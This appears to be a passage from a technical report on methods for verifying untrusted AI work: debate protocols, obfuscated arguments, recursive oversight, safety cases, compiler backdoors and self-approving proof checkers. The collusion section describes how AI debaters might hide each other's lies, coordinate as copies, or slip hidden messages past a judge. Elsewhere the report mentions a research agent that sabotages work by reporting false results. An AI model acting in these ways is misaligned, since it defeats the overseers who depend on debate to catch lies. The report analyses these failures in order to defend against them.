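Refereed delegation requires much less than a majority vote does, because it needs only one honest server. Suppose three servers each have an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. A majority vote can fail if two or more are corrupt, which happens about 0.7% of the time. Refereed delegation fails only if all three are corrupt, which happens about once in 8,000 times. If the three can only become corrupt together, neither method is safer than using a single server.

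The client still needs good reason to believe that one server is honest. If both servers report the same false answer, there is no dispute, so the judge doesn't check the answer. Verde, which adapts refereed delegation to the training and running of AI models, stops as soon as the final fingerprints match. If all the servers are dishonest but disagree, the judge exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining server's wrong answer.

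Honest servers can also disagree. Computers round off decimal numbers, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library that makes every chip add in the same order. It made training and running a language model with a billion parameters around 60% slower, which is small next to the slowdown from a cryptographic proof. But if every server uses the same library, a bug in it will give them all the same wrong answer, and again there will be no dispute.

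*Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that refereed protocols are simpler and much more efficient than protocols for a single untrusted server, and that one refereed protocol is in commercial use. Refereed protocols have these advantages in simplicity and efficiency because they assume that one server is honest, so a buyer should ask what justifies that assumption.

### Debate between AI models

Most requests to an AI model are not programs that two servers can run, but *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar arrangement for questions in ordinary language. Two AI models each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. The aim is to train models this way until honesty is the winning strategy.

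"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument. But if both debaters always make the best available reply, that line is evidence about all the others, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about who is better.

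Debate can also use the halving trick. There are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion. Suppose a debater claims there are 50,847,535. It must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and since the two counts have to add up to the false total, at least one is wrong. The rival points to a half with a wrong count, the debater splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add the two counts at each split and check whether that last number is prime.

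To work out how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm $H$ that gives a yes-or-no verdict in polynomial time. Without help, $H$ can settle only the questions it can compute for itself. If one model may offer evidence $x$, it can settle any question whose answer is "yes" exactly when some $x$ convinces it. If a rival may reply with $y$, the answer is "yes" when some $x$ survives every possible $y$. With a polynomial number of turns, the question becomes

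$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots),$$

and debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. Unlike an interactive proof with one prover, this does not require turning the judge's reasoning into algebra.

The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake within its limits and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Debate between real models depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they describe as empirical. Human judges may stick to their prior beliefs, or lose track of an argument even when they can follow each step. Some questions also require weighing many pieces of evidence, and it is not clear that arguing about one piece at a time will lead judges to weigh them correctly.

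Reading time seems to be less of a problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few bits of a debate a judge can inspect and still decide a question correctly. Proving that even one problem solvable in polynomial time needs more than $\log n + 6$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input, would improve the best known lower bounds on circuit size, which is notoriously hard to do. For an input of a million bits, that threshold is about 26 bits. The debaters may still have to do an enormous amount of work to produce the debate.

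### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, the rival has to know which half contains the error. A rival who knows that the total is wrong but cannot count the primes in either half can only guess. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano had been testing debate with people as both debaters and judges, and had changed the rules to stop debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. But they could not stop debaters from making arguments with a flaw that nobody could locate. The researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

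RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is believed to be far beyond any existing computer. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors. It picks a number $X$ and argues that no factor lies below $X$ and none above. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot tell which, because finding out would mean finding a factor. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, nearly every small claim the judge could check will be true. More generally, if an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the error only 1% of the time.

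Rejecting arguments like this would not solve the problem, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would defeat debate, since an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, where a debater could build an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing a sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater would either be defending something true or have collected many false assumptions to argue from.

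This greatly weakens the PSPACE result. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions whose full supporting argument the honest debater could check. Experts often know things they could not justify to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time, and the same may be true of AI models.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes a method, first proposed in 2023, that avoids obfuscation by making the first debater write out the whole argument. The rival can then check every step, and the judge looks only at the one the rival disputes. Both debaters need only polynomial time, and the number of times the judge must consult people does not grow with the length of the argument.

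The protocol set out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) allows for people giving different answers to the same question. At each step, the first debater estimates the probability that the next bit of the argument is 1. Each debater then contributes a random number, and the fractional part of the sum decides the bit. This prevents either debater from choosing a series of convenient but unlikely outcomes, which the original debate proposal did not prevent. If the other debater objects to an estimate, the judge samples human answers to that single question and rules against the first debater if the estimate is too far off.

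The theorem assumes that the argument is not too sensitive to small changes in human judgement. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most $\epsilon$, the probability of the final conclusion can shift by at most $K\epsilon$, for some modest $K$. The judge draws $192\,(150K)^2 \log 100$ samples, which is nearly 20 million even when $K = 1$ (with natural logarithms). Constants in proofs like this are usually far from the best possible, but even a fixed number of human answers may be more than anyone could collect.

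Writing out the whole argument can be impractical too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares it to documenting how and why every part of a piece of software works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in a form that an AI model can judge, but too long for the model ever to produce in a form that people can judge.

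Keeping evidence secret in a debate is also difficult. When a claim rests on private evidence, such as a developer's training data, the prover in doubly-efficient debate announces that evidence at the start. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be reduced to a single-prover argument, so an impossibility result about hiding evidence in such arguments also applies to debate. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a secret when the claim is about an ordinary computation, but the impossibility result concerns computations that consult an oracle, such as human judgement.

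Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting a claim into parts without writing everything out. A prover splits the claim, and an estimator estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

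Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover can gain only by finding a probability that it knows is too high or knows is too low, but whichever part it picks will be true about nine times in ten, as the estimator predicted. The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

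Under the theorem, an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover's reward low using a limited multiple of the prover's computing power, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can win only if it can answer every sub-question its argument raises and the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies this kind of stability with fractional block sensitivity, an existing measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs change its output.

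Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho = 4$. An argument that directly combines 100 essential steps has $\rho = 100$, because if each step is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, some step is always wrong. The protocol may reject a correct argument of this kind. This is a reasonable tradeoff for rejecting obfuscated arguments, but it affects the sort of long, exact reasoning that people might most want help with.

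The numbers in the theorem are also discouraging if taken literally. An honest prover can guarantee itself an expected payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument. With $\rho = 4$ and ten levels, this is about one in four million. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than this for the payoff to distinguish honest from dishonest provers, and the extra computation it needs grows in proportion to

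$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $q$ is the number of parts in each split, $n$ is the length of the question and $\eta$ is the error allowed. With ten parts, the factor $2^{3q}$ is already about a billion. These are bounds that the proof needs, and a trained model might do much better, but the theorem gives no assurance that it would.

An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors. Anyone who relies on a debate because of a theorem also relies on the theorem's proof being correct.

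### Chains of AI assistants

In recursive oversight, people judge stronger models with help from weaker ones they already trust, whereas debate uses two models of similar ability. In iterated amplification, as Irving and colleagues describe it, a person who can't answer a question directly breaks it into easier ones. An AI model answers these, the person combines the answers, and developers train the model on the result. The improved model can then help with harder questions.

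Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to evaluation. People rate an AI model's work, and developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then use its predictions to train the AI. When the work becomes too hard for people to rate, they get help from AI assistants trained in the same way on simpler tasks. To judge a long computer program, for example, a person might ask one assistant to look for security holes and another to summarise the design.

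Both methods are chains of trust, since each model is only as reliable as the help people had in training it. Let $e_k$ be the probability that an answer at level $k$ is wrong. Suppose that each answer at the next level needs $m$ answers from this one, all of them correct, and that combining them goes wrong with probability $s$. Then

$$e_{k+1} \leq s + m\,e_k.$$

If $s = 0.1\%$, $m = 5$ and the first level is wrong 0.1% of the time, the upper limits on the error rates for the next three levels are 0.6%, 3.1% and 15.6%. The risks multiply from level to level because each answer depends on several others, whereas the risks along a simple chain of verifiers only add up.

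A person can combine answers in a way that tolerates some mistakes, such as asking three models the same question and taking the majority answer. If each model is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, but errors that all three share still go undetected, as they do with a pair of verifiers. More generally, stability replaces $m$ in the formula with $\rho$, which is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its sub-answers. So unless errors are somewhat independent, no way of combining answers can reliably make the next level more accurate than the last. Copies of one model are unlikely to provide much independence.

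Errors can also become more common as they pass through training. Suppose an assistant overlooks a rare kind of security hole. People who rely on it will overrate programs with such holes, and the reward model will learn to overrate them too. If leaving the hole in makes a program shorter or faster, the next AI model, trained to get high ratings, may learn to do so regularly. An overseer who measured how often the assistant missed holes in ordinary programs would then underestimate how often it misses them in the new model's programs.

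Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments may limit amplification as well as debate, because in both cases someone has to find the sub-question with the wrong answer.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched one based on debate, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The safety case rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it does not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the second claim.

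Training may not make a model good at debate. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. A debater that starts lying again could then win. A model might also, by chance or on purpose, never try the strategies that training is supposed to reward, so Buhl and colleagues want guarantees that the model explores enough of the possible strategies.

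The theorems do not establish even the second claim on their own. They treat human judgement as the source of truth, so they do not show that the judges are right. They also guarantee accuracy only on average. If the conditions for prover-estimator debate are met and training reaches an equilibrium, the model answers correctly on at least a share $1 - 5\epsilon$ of the questions it was trained on, for some small $\epsilon$. A model could meet this bound and still be wrong on the few questions where errors would do the most damage.

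The third claim is necessary because the debate may stop when training does. Irving and colleagues planned to show users only the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that users often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer without another model arguing against it. This arrangement is called consultancy. In experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant often argued for the wrong answer. To keep the model honest, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train it while it is in use.

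Occasional errors are tolerable if it takes many of them to cause serious harm. A research agent that fakes one result in a thousand may do little damage if people repeat the important experiments, but a single dishonest answer about whether to disable a security system could cause serious harm.

If an overseer is 90% confident in each of the four claims, the whole argument could be as little as 60% likely to hold, because the doubts may add up. If the claims are independent, it is about 66% likely to hold. Improving the theorem can reduce only the doubt about the second claim.

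### Would the debaters collude?

Refereed delegation gives the servers no built-in reason to disagree. If a client pays both of them a fixed fee, they can agree on a false answer, skip the computation and both get paid. Debate seems safer because it is zero-sum. A debater that stays quiet about its rival's lie gives up a point it could have won, and no deal between the two can increase their combined score.

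Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, to make the game feel less hostile. They concluded that this would make things worse, because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty and the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also noted that a debater able to hack the software running the debate could arrange for both sides to win forever. The other debater could still win by exposing the attempt, but it would have to prefer an ordinary victory to a permanent shared one.

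Playing repeatedly doesn't change this if the debaters care only about their scores, because the scores from any number of zero-sum games add up to zero. Repetition makes a large difference if they also share a goal. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores $-1$, and both debaters gain $g$ whenever the judge accepts a certain falsehood. A debater that sees its rival's lie gets 1 for exposing it and $-1 + g$ for keeping quiet, so in a single debate it will keep quiet only if $g$ is more than 2.

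Now suppose that the same two debaters meet indefinitely and take turns lying, that exposing a lie ends the arrangement for good, and that honest debates are worth 0 to each on average. If each debate counts for a fraction $\delta$ as much as the one before, keeping quiet pays when

$$g > \frac{(1-\delta)(2+\delta)}{1+\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 0.99$, the right-hand side is about 0.015, so a shared interest less than a hundredth as strong as before is enough. If $g$ is zero, keeping quiet is never worthwhile, so repeated play strengthens a shared motive but does not create one.

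AI debaters would not necessarily be in this position. Developers can run each debate separately, so that the models have no memory of earlier ones, and training rewards whichever behaviour wins the current debate. A habit of keeping quiet should therefore disappear, provided that the model sometimes tries speaking up. But two copies of one model may be able to coordinate without a shared history, because each can predict the other's behaviour by considering what it would do itself, and they may well have acquired the same goals in training. Irving and colleagues favoured using copies because equally strong debaters can better refute each other's lies. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to spot but might also make coordination easier. Experiments are needed to establish whether current models collude in practice.

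Debaters might also communicate through the debate itself. Holland and colleagues note that many different arguments can lead to the same correct verdict, so a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. In doubly-efficient debate with $K = 1$, the judge's test allows each probability estimate to be off by up to about 1/600, and a debater could shift its estimates within that range to carry a hidden message. Each estimate would reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. By a rough calculation, sending one bit would take over a hundred thousand rounds. Holland and colleagues studied messages that reach the judge, but a rival could read them too. They propose checking for consistent bias across many rounds, which makes this kind of signalling harder but gives the judge more work.

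Collusion would matter less if the judge did not need a truthful debater. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reports that Chen, Kalai and Xi began work on this in 2026. In their protocols, the judge checks computations that consult an oracle, and does not have to assume that any prover is truthful. The general impossibility result still stands, so these protocols work only for certain classes of computation. For other questions, an overseer who relies on debate needs evidence that at least one debater would rather win than let the other's lie pass.

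## Theory: whether a verifier can vouch for itself or its successor

Every method so far takes something as given, such as a judge who follows the rules, one honest server or a working proof checker. When that starting point is a program, even a skilled overseer can't always tell whether to trust it by reading its source code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which described a back door that left no trace in any source code.

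### A back door with no trace in the source

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into an executable, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. The C compiler is itself a C program, so an older version has to translate each new one.

Information can remain in a compiler's executable after it has been removed from the source. Thompson's harmless example concerns the codes that C programmers type for invisible characters, such as `\n` for a new line. The compiler's source handles this code by returning `\n`, without giving the character's number. The number comes from the older executable that compiles the source. To add a new code, `\v` for a vertical tab, Thompson had to write its number, 11, in the source and compile it once. He could then replace the 11 with `\v`, and every later compiler inherited the number even though it no longer appeared in the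 source.

The back door works the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added code that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. This requires a program that can reproduce its own text, a well-known programming exercise. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted the alterations from the source. Someone could now read every line of source for the compiler and the login program, find nothing wrong, recompile both, and still end up with the back door.

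Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson subverted another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and that nobody detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes, reports that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that is right, the colleague discovered the attack through a bug in it, not by reading the source. The idea predates Thompson's lecture. Wheeler traces it to Karger and Schell, who described it in 1974 after examining the security of the Multics operating system.

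An overseer cannot establish that a verifier is trustworthy by reading its source code alone. The trusted computing base of a proof checker also includes the compiler that produced it, the compiler that produced that compiler, and so on. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves. He added that he could have hidden the fault at a lower level, such as the processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to find. Since hardly anyone builds a whole computer alone, most people must rely on the honesty of whoever wrote the software.

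### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the first. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler's executable and $s$ the source code it supposedly came from. Let $B$ be a C compiler from somewhere else, and write $c(s, B)$ for the executable $B$ produces from $s$.

The overseer first uses $B$ to compile $s$. The result will not look like $A$, because different compilers choose different machine instructions. But it is a translation of the same source, so it should behave as $A$ is supposed to behave, and in particular it should produce the same output when it compiles something. The overseer therefore uses it to compile $s$ again, and checks whether

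$$c(s,\, c(s, B)) = A,$$

bit for bit. If $A$ contains Thompson's back door and $B$ does not, the first result will be clean, so the second will be clean too, and it will differ from $A$. When an older version of the compiler produced $A$, the overseer compiles the older version's source first, then uses the result to compile $A$'s source.

The exact comparison is clever because any computer can check whether two files are identical, whereas deciding whether two different executables do the same thing is extremely difficult, and no algorithm can do it in general. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small one that he knew to be maliciously corrupted.

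The second compiler can be slow, lack most features, or even contain a back door, provided the back door has no effect on this test. A bug in it will usually make the files differ, which raises a false alarm instead of hiding an attack. To hide the attack, $B$ would have to recognise $s$ and insert code that led to exactly the same bits as $A$. Suppose the overseer puts a 1% chance on $A$ being corrupt and, if it is, a 5% chance on the attacker having planted a matching attack in $B$. If the files then match, the chance of a hidden attack is about 0.05%.

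In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed together far more often than chance predicted. Wheeler argues that this result mostly doesn't count against the method. Two teams can easily make the same mistake on a difficult part of a specification, but nobody writes a self-reproducing back door by accident. The method could still miss a bug that both compilers share, but it isn't meant to find ordinary bugs.

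Using $B$ for everything would be inconvenient and would make $B$ the new root of trust, so an attacker would only have to corrupt $B$. With the comparison, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and the overseer can repeat the test with a third.

The method works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input and the overseer knows exactly how the compiler's makers built it. Wheeler found that many organisations had not recorded enough to rebuild their own executables. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code. With AI models, this last step is the hardest. They may pick up hidden traits from other models whose output they train on, and even if developers could reproduce a training run bit for bit, nobody can read a training set and tell everything a model will learn from it.

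### What a formal system cannot prove about itself

An overseer who has ruled out a corrupt executable may still doubt the verifier's rules of reasoning. It would be convenient if a proof checker could remove that doubt by proving that its own rules are reliable.

Let $T$ be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is an example. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ when $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$, and $\Box_T\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$", which $T$ can itself express and reason about. $T$ is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as $0 = 1$. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove that it is:

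$$T \nvdash \neg\Box_T(0=1).$$

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be little reason to trust it anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

Löb's theorem extends the result to individual claims. The overseer might want $T$ to prove, for some particular $\varphi$, that if $T$ proves $\varphi$ then $\varphi$ is true. According to the theorem, $T$ can do this only when it already proves $\varphi$:

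$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that reads "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$." If $T$ proved $\psi$, it could also prove that $\psi$ is provable, and $\varphi$ would follow. $T$ can formalize this argument, so it proves that if $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is provable. Now assume that $T$ also proves $\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi$. Then it proves that if $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is true. This is what $\psi$ asserts, so $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore $\varphi$. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which $\varphi$ is $0=1$.

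### Agents that approve their successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied these theorems to AI agents that build other agents. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor much like itself, with similar goals, which would then approve another, so that the pattern repeated like tiles on a floor. The theorems make this difficult, a problem that became known as the Löbian obstacle.

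Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show the difficulty with a simple design. An agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester, which may be brilliant but nobody fully trusts, can propose another action, together with a proof in $T$ that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. People who trust $T$ can rely on this agent without trusting the suggester, because they could recheck the proof.

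Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a new version that has a better suggester and the same checker. To approve this, the agent has to prove that the new version will do at least as well as the default. From the new version's code, it can prove that the new version will depart from the default only when there is a proof in $T$ that the departure is at least as good. It then has to infer that the departure really is at least as good. The agent's designers can infer this because they believe that $T$ proves only true things. But the agent reasons inside $T$, and Löb's theorem rules out a general proof in $T$ that whatever $T$ proves is true. The agent therefore has to reject an obviously harmless upgrade.

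A system can't avoid this problem by working out each of its new version's future actions and checking them one at a time. MIRI's *New report: Vingean Reflection* (2015), which presents later work by the same two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms. Human overseers are in the same position. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict the chess computer's moves, or they could have played world-class chess themselves, but they understood the program well enough to know that it was trying to win.

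Adding an axiom to $T$ that whatever $T$ proves is true does not solve the problem, because by Gödel's theorem it makes $T$ inconsistent. The procrastination paradox illustrates what goes wrong. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. Each minute it can press the button or leave everything, including its own code, as it is. It reasons that if it waits, then a minute from now it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way every minute and never presses the button.

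Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent can reason this way without formal logic if it trusts its successor's judgement enough. A series of reviewers could make the same mistake if each skipped a difficult check because they expected the next reviewer, who thinks the same way, to ensure it was done. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox because it can't trust its successor, so it presses the button. Any solution to the obstacle must therefore allow some trust in successors, but less than this.

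The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Fallenstein and Soares found that such a machine can't justify a rewrite into another machine that relies on the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any change is better than staying as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept a proof of anything and so, by luck, adopt the best possible plan. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove its theory consistent.

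Löb's theorem can also help two programs coordinate. Suppose two copies of a verifier can read each other's code, and each will pass the other's faulty work if it finds a proof that the other will do the same. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that both pass. If $\varphi$ has a proof, both copies will find it and pass, so $\varphi$ will be true. This implication is provable from the code, so by Löb's theorem $\varphi$ has a proof, and both copies pass. The argument still works if each copy searches only proofs up to some sufficiently large length. Real AI models don't decide what to do by searching for proofs, but the example shows that copies can collude without exchanging messages or sharing a history.

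### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ with the added axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_7$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_6$, which can approve one that reasons in $T_5$, and so on. In this example from Fallenstein and Soares, the process has to stop after seven successors, when it reaches $T_0$.

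Starting at $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ would allow as many rewrites as anyone is likely to need, but other problems remain. Successors are supposed to be more capable than their makers, yet each would have to use a weaker logic. Two agents also couldn't trust each other's proofs. If $T$ proves that $T'$ is reliable, and $T'$ proves that $T$ is consistent, then $T$ can use that result to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. In this setting, an agent can trust only agents that use weaker theories, and people have to justify the strongest theory in some other way.

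Another solution limits which of its successor's claims an agent trusts. Fallenstein found an endless series of theories that prove only true things. Each theory can prove that any statement of a certain kind proved by the next theory is true. These are statements that a computer-checkable condition, such as "up to time $t$, the AI has not destroyed the world", holds at every time $t$. Because the series has no last member, the agent can rewrite itself indefinitely. "The button will eventually get pressed" is not a statement of this kind, so the procrastinating agent could not use this form of trust to justify waiting. For the same reason, the agent cannot directly rely on a successor's proof that something good will eventually happen. Fallenstein and Soares partly recover such goals by making later rewards count for less, so that everything after a certain date can make only a small difference.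 They considered the overall problem still open.

Agents could also reason with probabilities instead of certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not block such agents. Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Using probabilities does not remove every problem, since one earlier system that used them fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Small doubts also add up over generations, as they do along any chain of trust.

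It is unclear how far this applies to real AI systems. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They chose it because it suits reasoning about programs, and because they expect an AI seeking very high confidence in a successor's code would use something like it. The obstacle therefore matters mainly to anyone who plans to have one AI system certify the next by formal proof.

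### A small checker that approves stronger ones

Something close to that plan already works in theorem proving. Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people build formal proofs and checks them. It starts from a kernel of 1,700 lines of code and replaces its own proof checker with a series of more powerful ones (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*).

The original checker takes up about 800 of those lines and accepts only proofs that spell out every step. Such proofs can be too long to be practical. A command called "switch" lets the user install a new checker that accepts larger steps, such as simplifying a whole expression at once. Before it obeys, the kernel requires a proof, which the current checker must accept, of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim. Let $T$ be Milawa's logic. Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of $\varphi$,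 a full proof of $\varphi$ must exist that the original checker would accept:

$$\text{new checker accepts } \varphi \;\to\; \Box_T\varphi.$$

Each time Milawa starts, it works through a series of these checkers, from level 2, which handles simple logical steps, to level 11, which carries out the high-level methods people use to find proofs.

Löb's theorem is not an obstacle because the fidelity claim concludes $\Box_T\varphi$, not $\varphi$. The current checker has to establish only that whatever the new one accepts is provable in $T$. It does not have to establish that whatever $T$ proves is true. The new checker can therefore prove only what the original could have proved with enough time and memory, and its only advantage is that its proofs are shorter. If $T$ is sound and the kernel applies it correctly, all the later checkers are sound too, so adding levels does not add risk in the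 way that adding auditors to a chain does.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a similar rule for self-improving systems in general, requiring a proof for every change a system makes to itself. An AI agent could follow Milawa's example by accepting only successors whose every action has a proof that the original checker would accept. People would then have to decide for themselves, once, whether to believe what $T$ proves about safety. However, no successor could ever adopt a stronger logic. The proofs would also have to describe the world correctly, which is much harder than describing a proof checker.

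Davis and Myreen used another theorem prover, HOL4, to justify Milawa from outside. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that the runtime, the software that executes the kernel, does so correctly. Thompson's attack would normally enter through the runtime. Comparable runtimes have between 15 and 50 megabytes of source code, and theorem provers generally rely on them without proof that they work. Davis and Myreen wrote their own runtime, with 8,200 lines of machine code, and proved the machine code itself correct, so no compiler could corrupt it after the proof. The final theorem guarantees that Milawa will never accept a false statement, however anyone uses the switch command.

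The guarantee still depends on several unproved assumptions. A 200-line C program, translated by an ordinary compiler, has to set aside memory correctly before the verified code starts. The processor has to behave as its mathematical model predicts. The formal definition of the logic has to match what people mean by it, and anyone who uses Milawa still has to read the statement it has proved. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes a family of more recent checkers verified in HOL4 and lists similar assumptions for them, including trust in the computer that runs HOL4.

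HOL4 is the root of trust here. Milawa can't prove HOL4 consistent, because HOL4 proves that Milawa's logic is sound and could therefore use such a proof to establish its own consistency. Other theorem provers in the same family can recheck HOL4's work, although Davis and Myreen noted in 2015 that this was still difficult for proofs with scripts tens of thousands of lines long.

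## Proof-carrying code and the record of small proof checkers

Milawa installs a new checker only after checking a proof about it, and proof-carrying code applies the same rule to ordinary programs from unknown sources. Engineers have built such systems since the 1990s, and other researchers have looked for ways the guarantees fail.

### How a program can carry a proof

A packet filter is a small program that picks out the network traffic an application wants, such as every message from one address. It runs fastest inside the core of the operating system, where one bad instruction can overwrite anything in memory. In the 1990s engineers protected the core by interpreting the filter one instruction at a time, inserting a check before each use of memory, or requiring a safe programming language. All three methods made filters slower. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula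 and Lee (1996) proposed checking a proof once and then running the filter at full speed.

The host, which is the computer that will run the filter, first publishes a safety policy. Under this policy, a filter may read the packet and a small scratch area of memory, may write only to the scratch area, and must not modify certain registers. The policy includes a precondition, which is a condition the host guarantees will hold when it starts the filter, for example that a packet of the stated length is at the stated address.

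From the filter's machine code, the host then computes a **verification condition**, a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the filter obeys the policy. Suppose a filter needs the eight bytes that start 120 bytes into a packet. Let $p$ be the packet's address and $n$ its length in bytes. The filter tests whether $n \geq 128$, stops if not, and otherwise reads eight bytes at $p + 120$. The host works backwards from the last instruction. The read is safe if $\mathrm{rd}(p+120)$ holds, meaning that the filter may read eight bytes from that address. Since the filter reaches the read only when $n \geq 128$, the condition for the whole program is

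$$n \geq 128 \;\to\; \mathrm{rd}(p+120).$$

Under the precondition, $\mathrm{rd}(p+i)$ holds whenever $i$ is a multiple of eight between 0 and $n-8$. The filter's author has to supply the proof, which is easy here because 120 is a multiple of eight and, if $n$ is at least 128, 120 is at most $n-8$.

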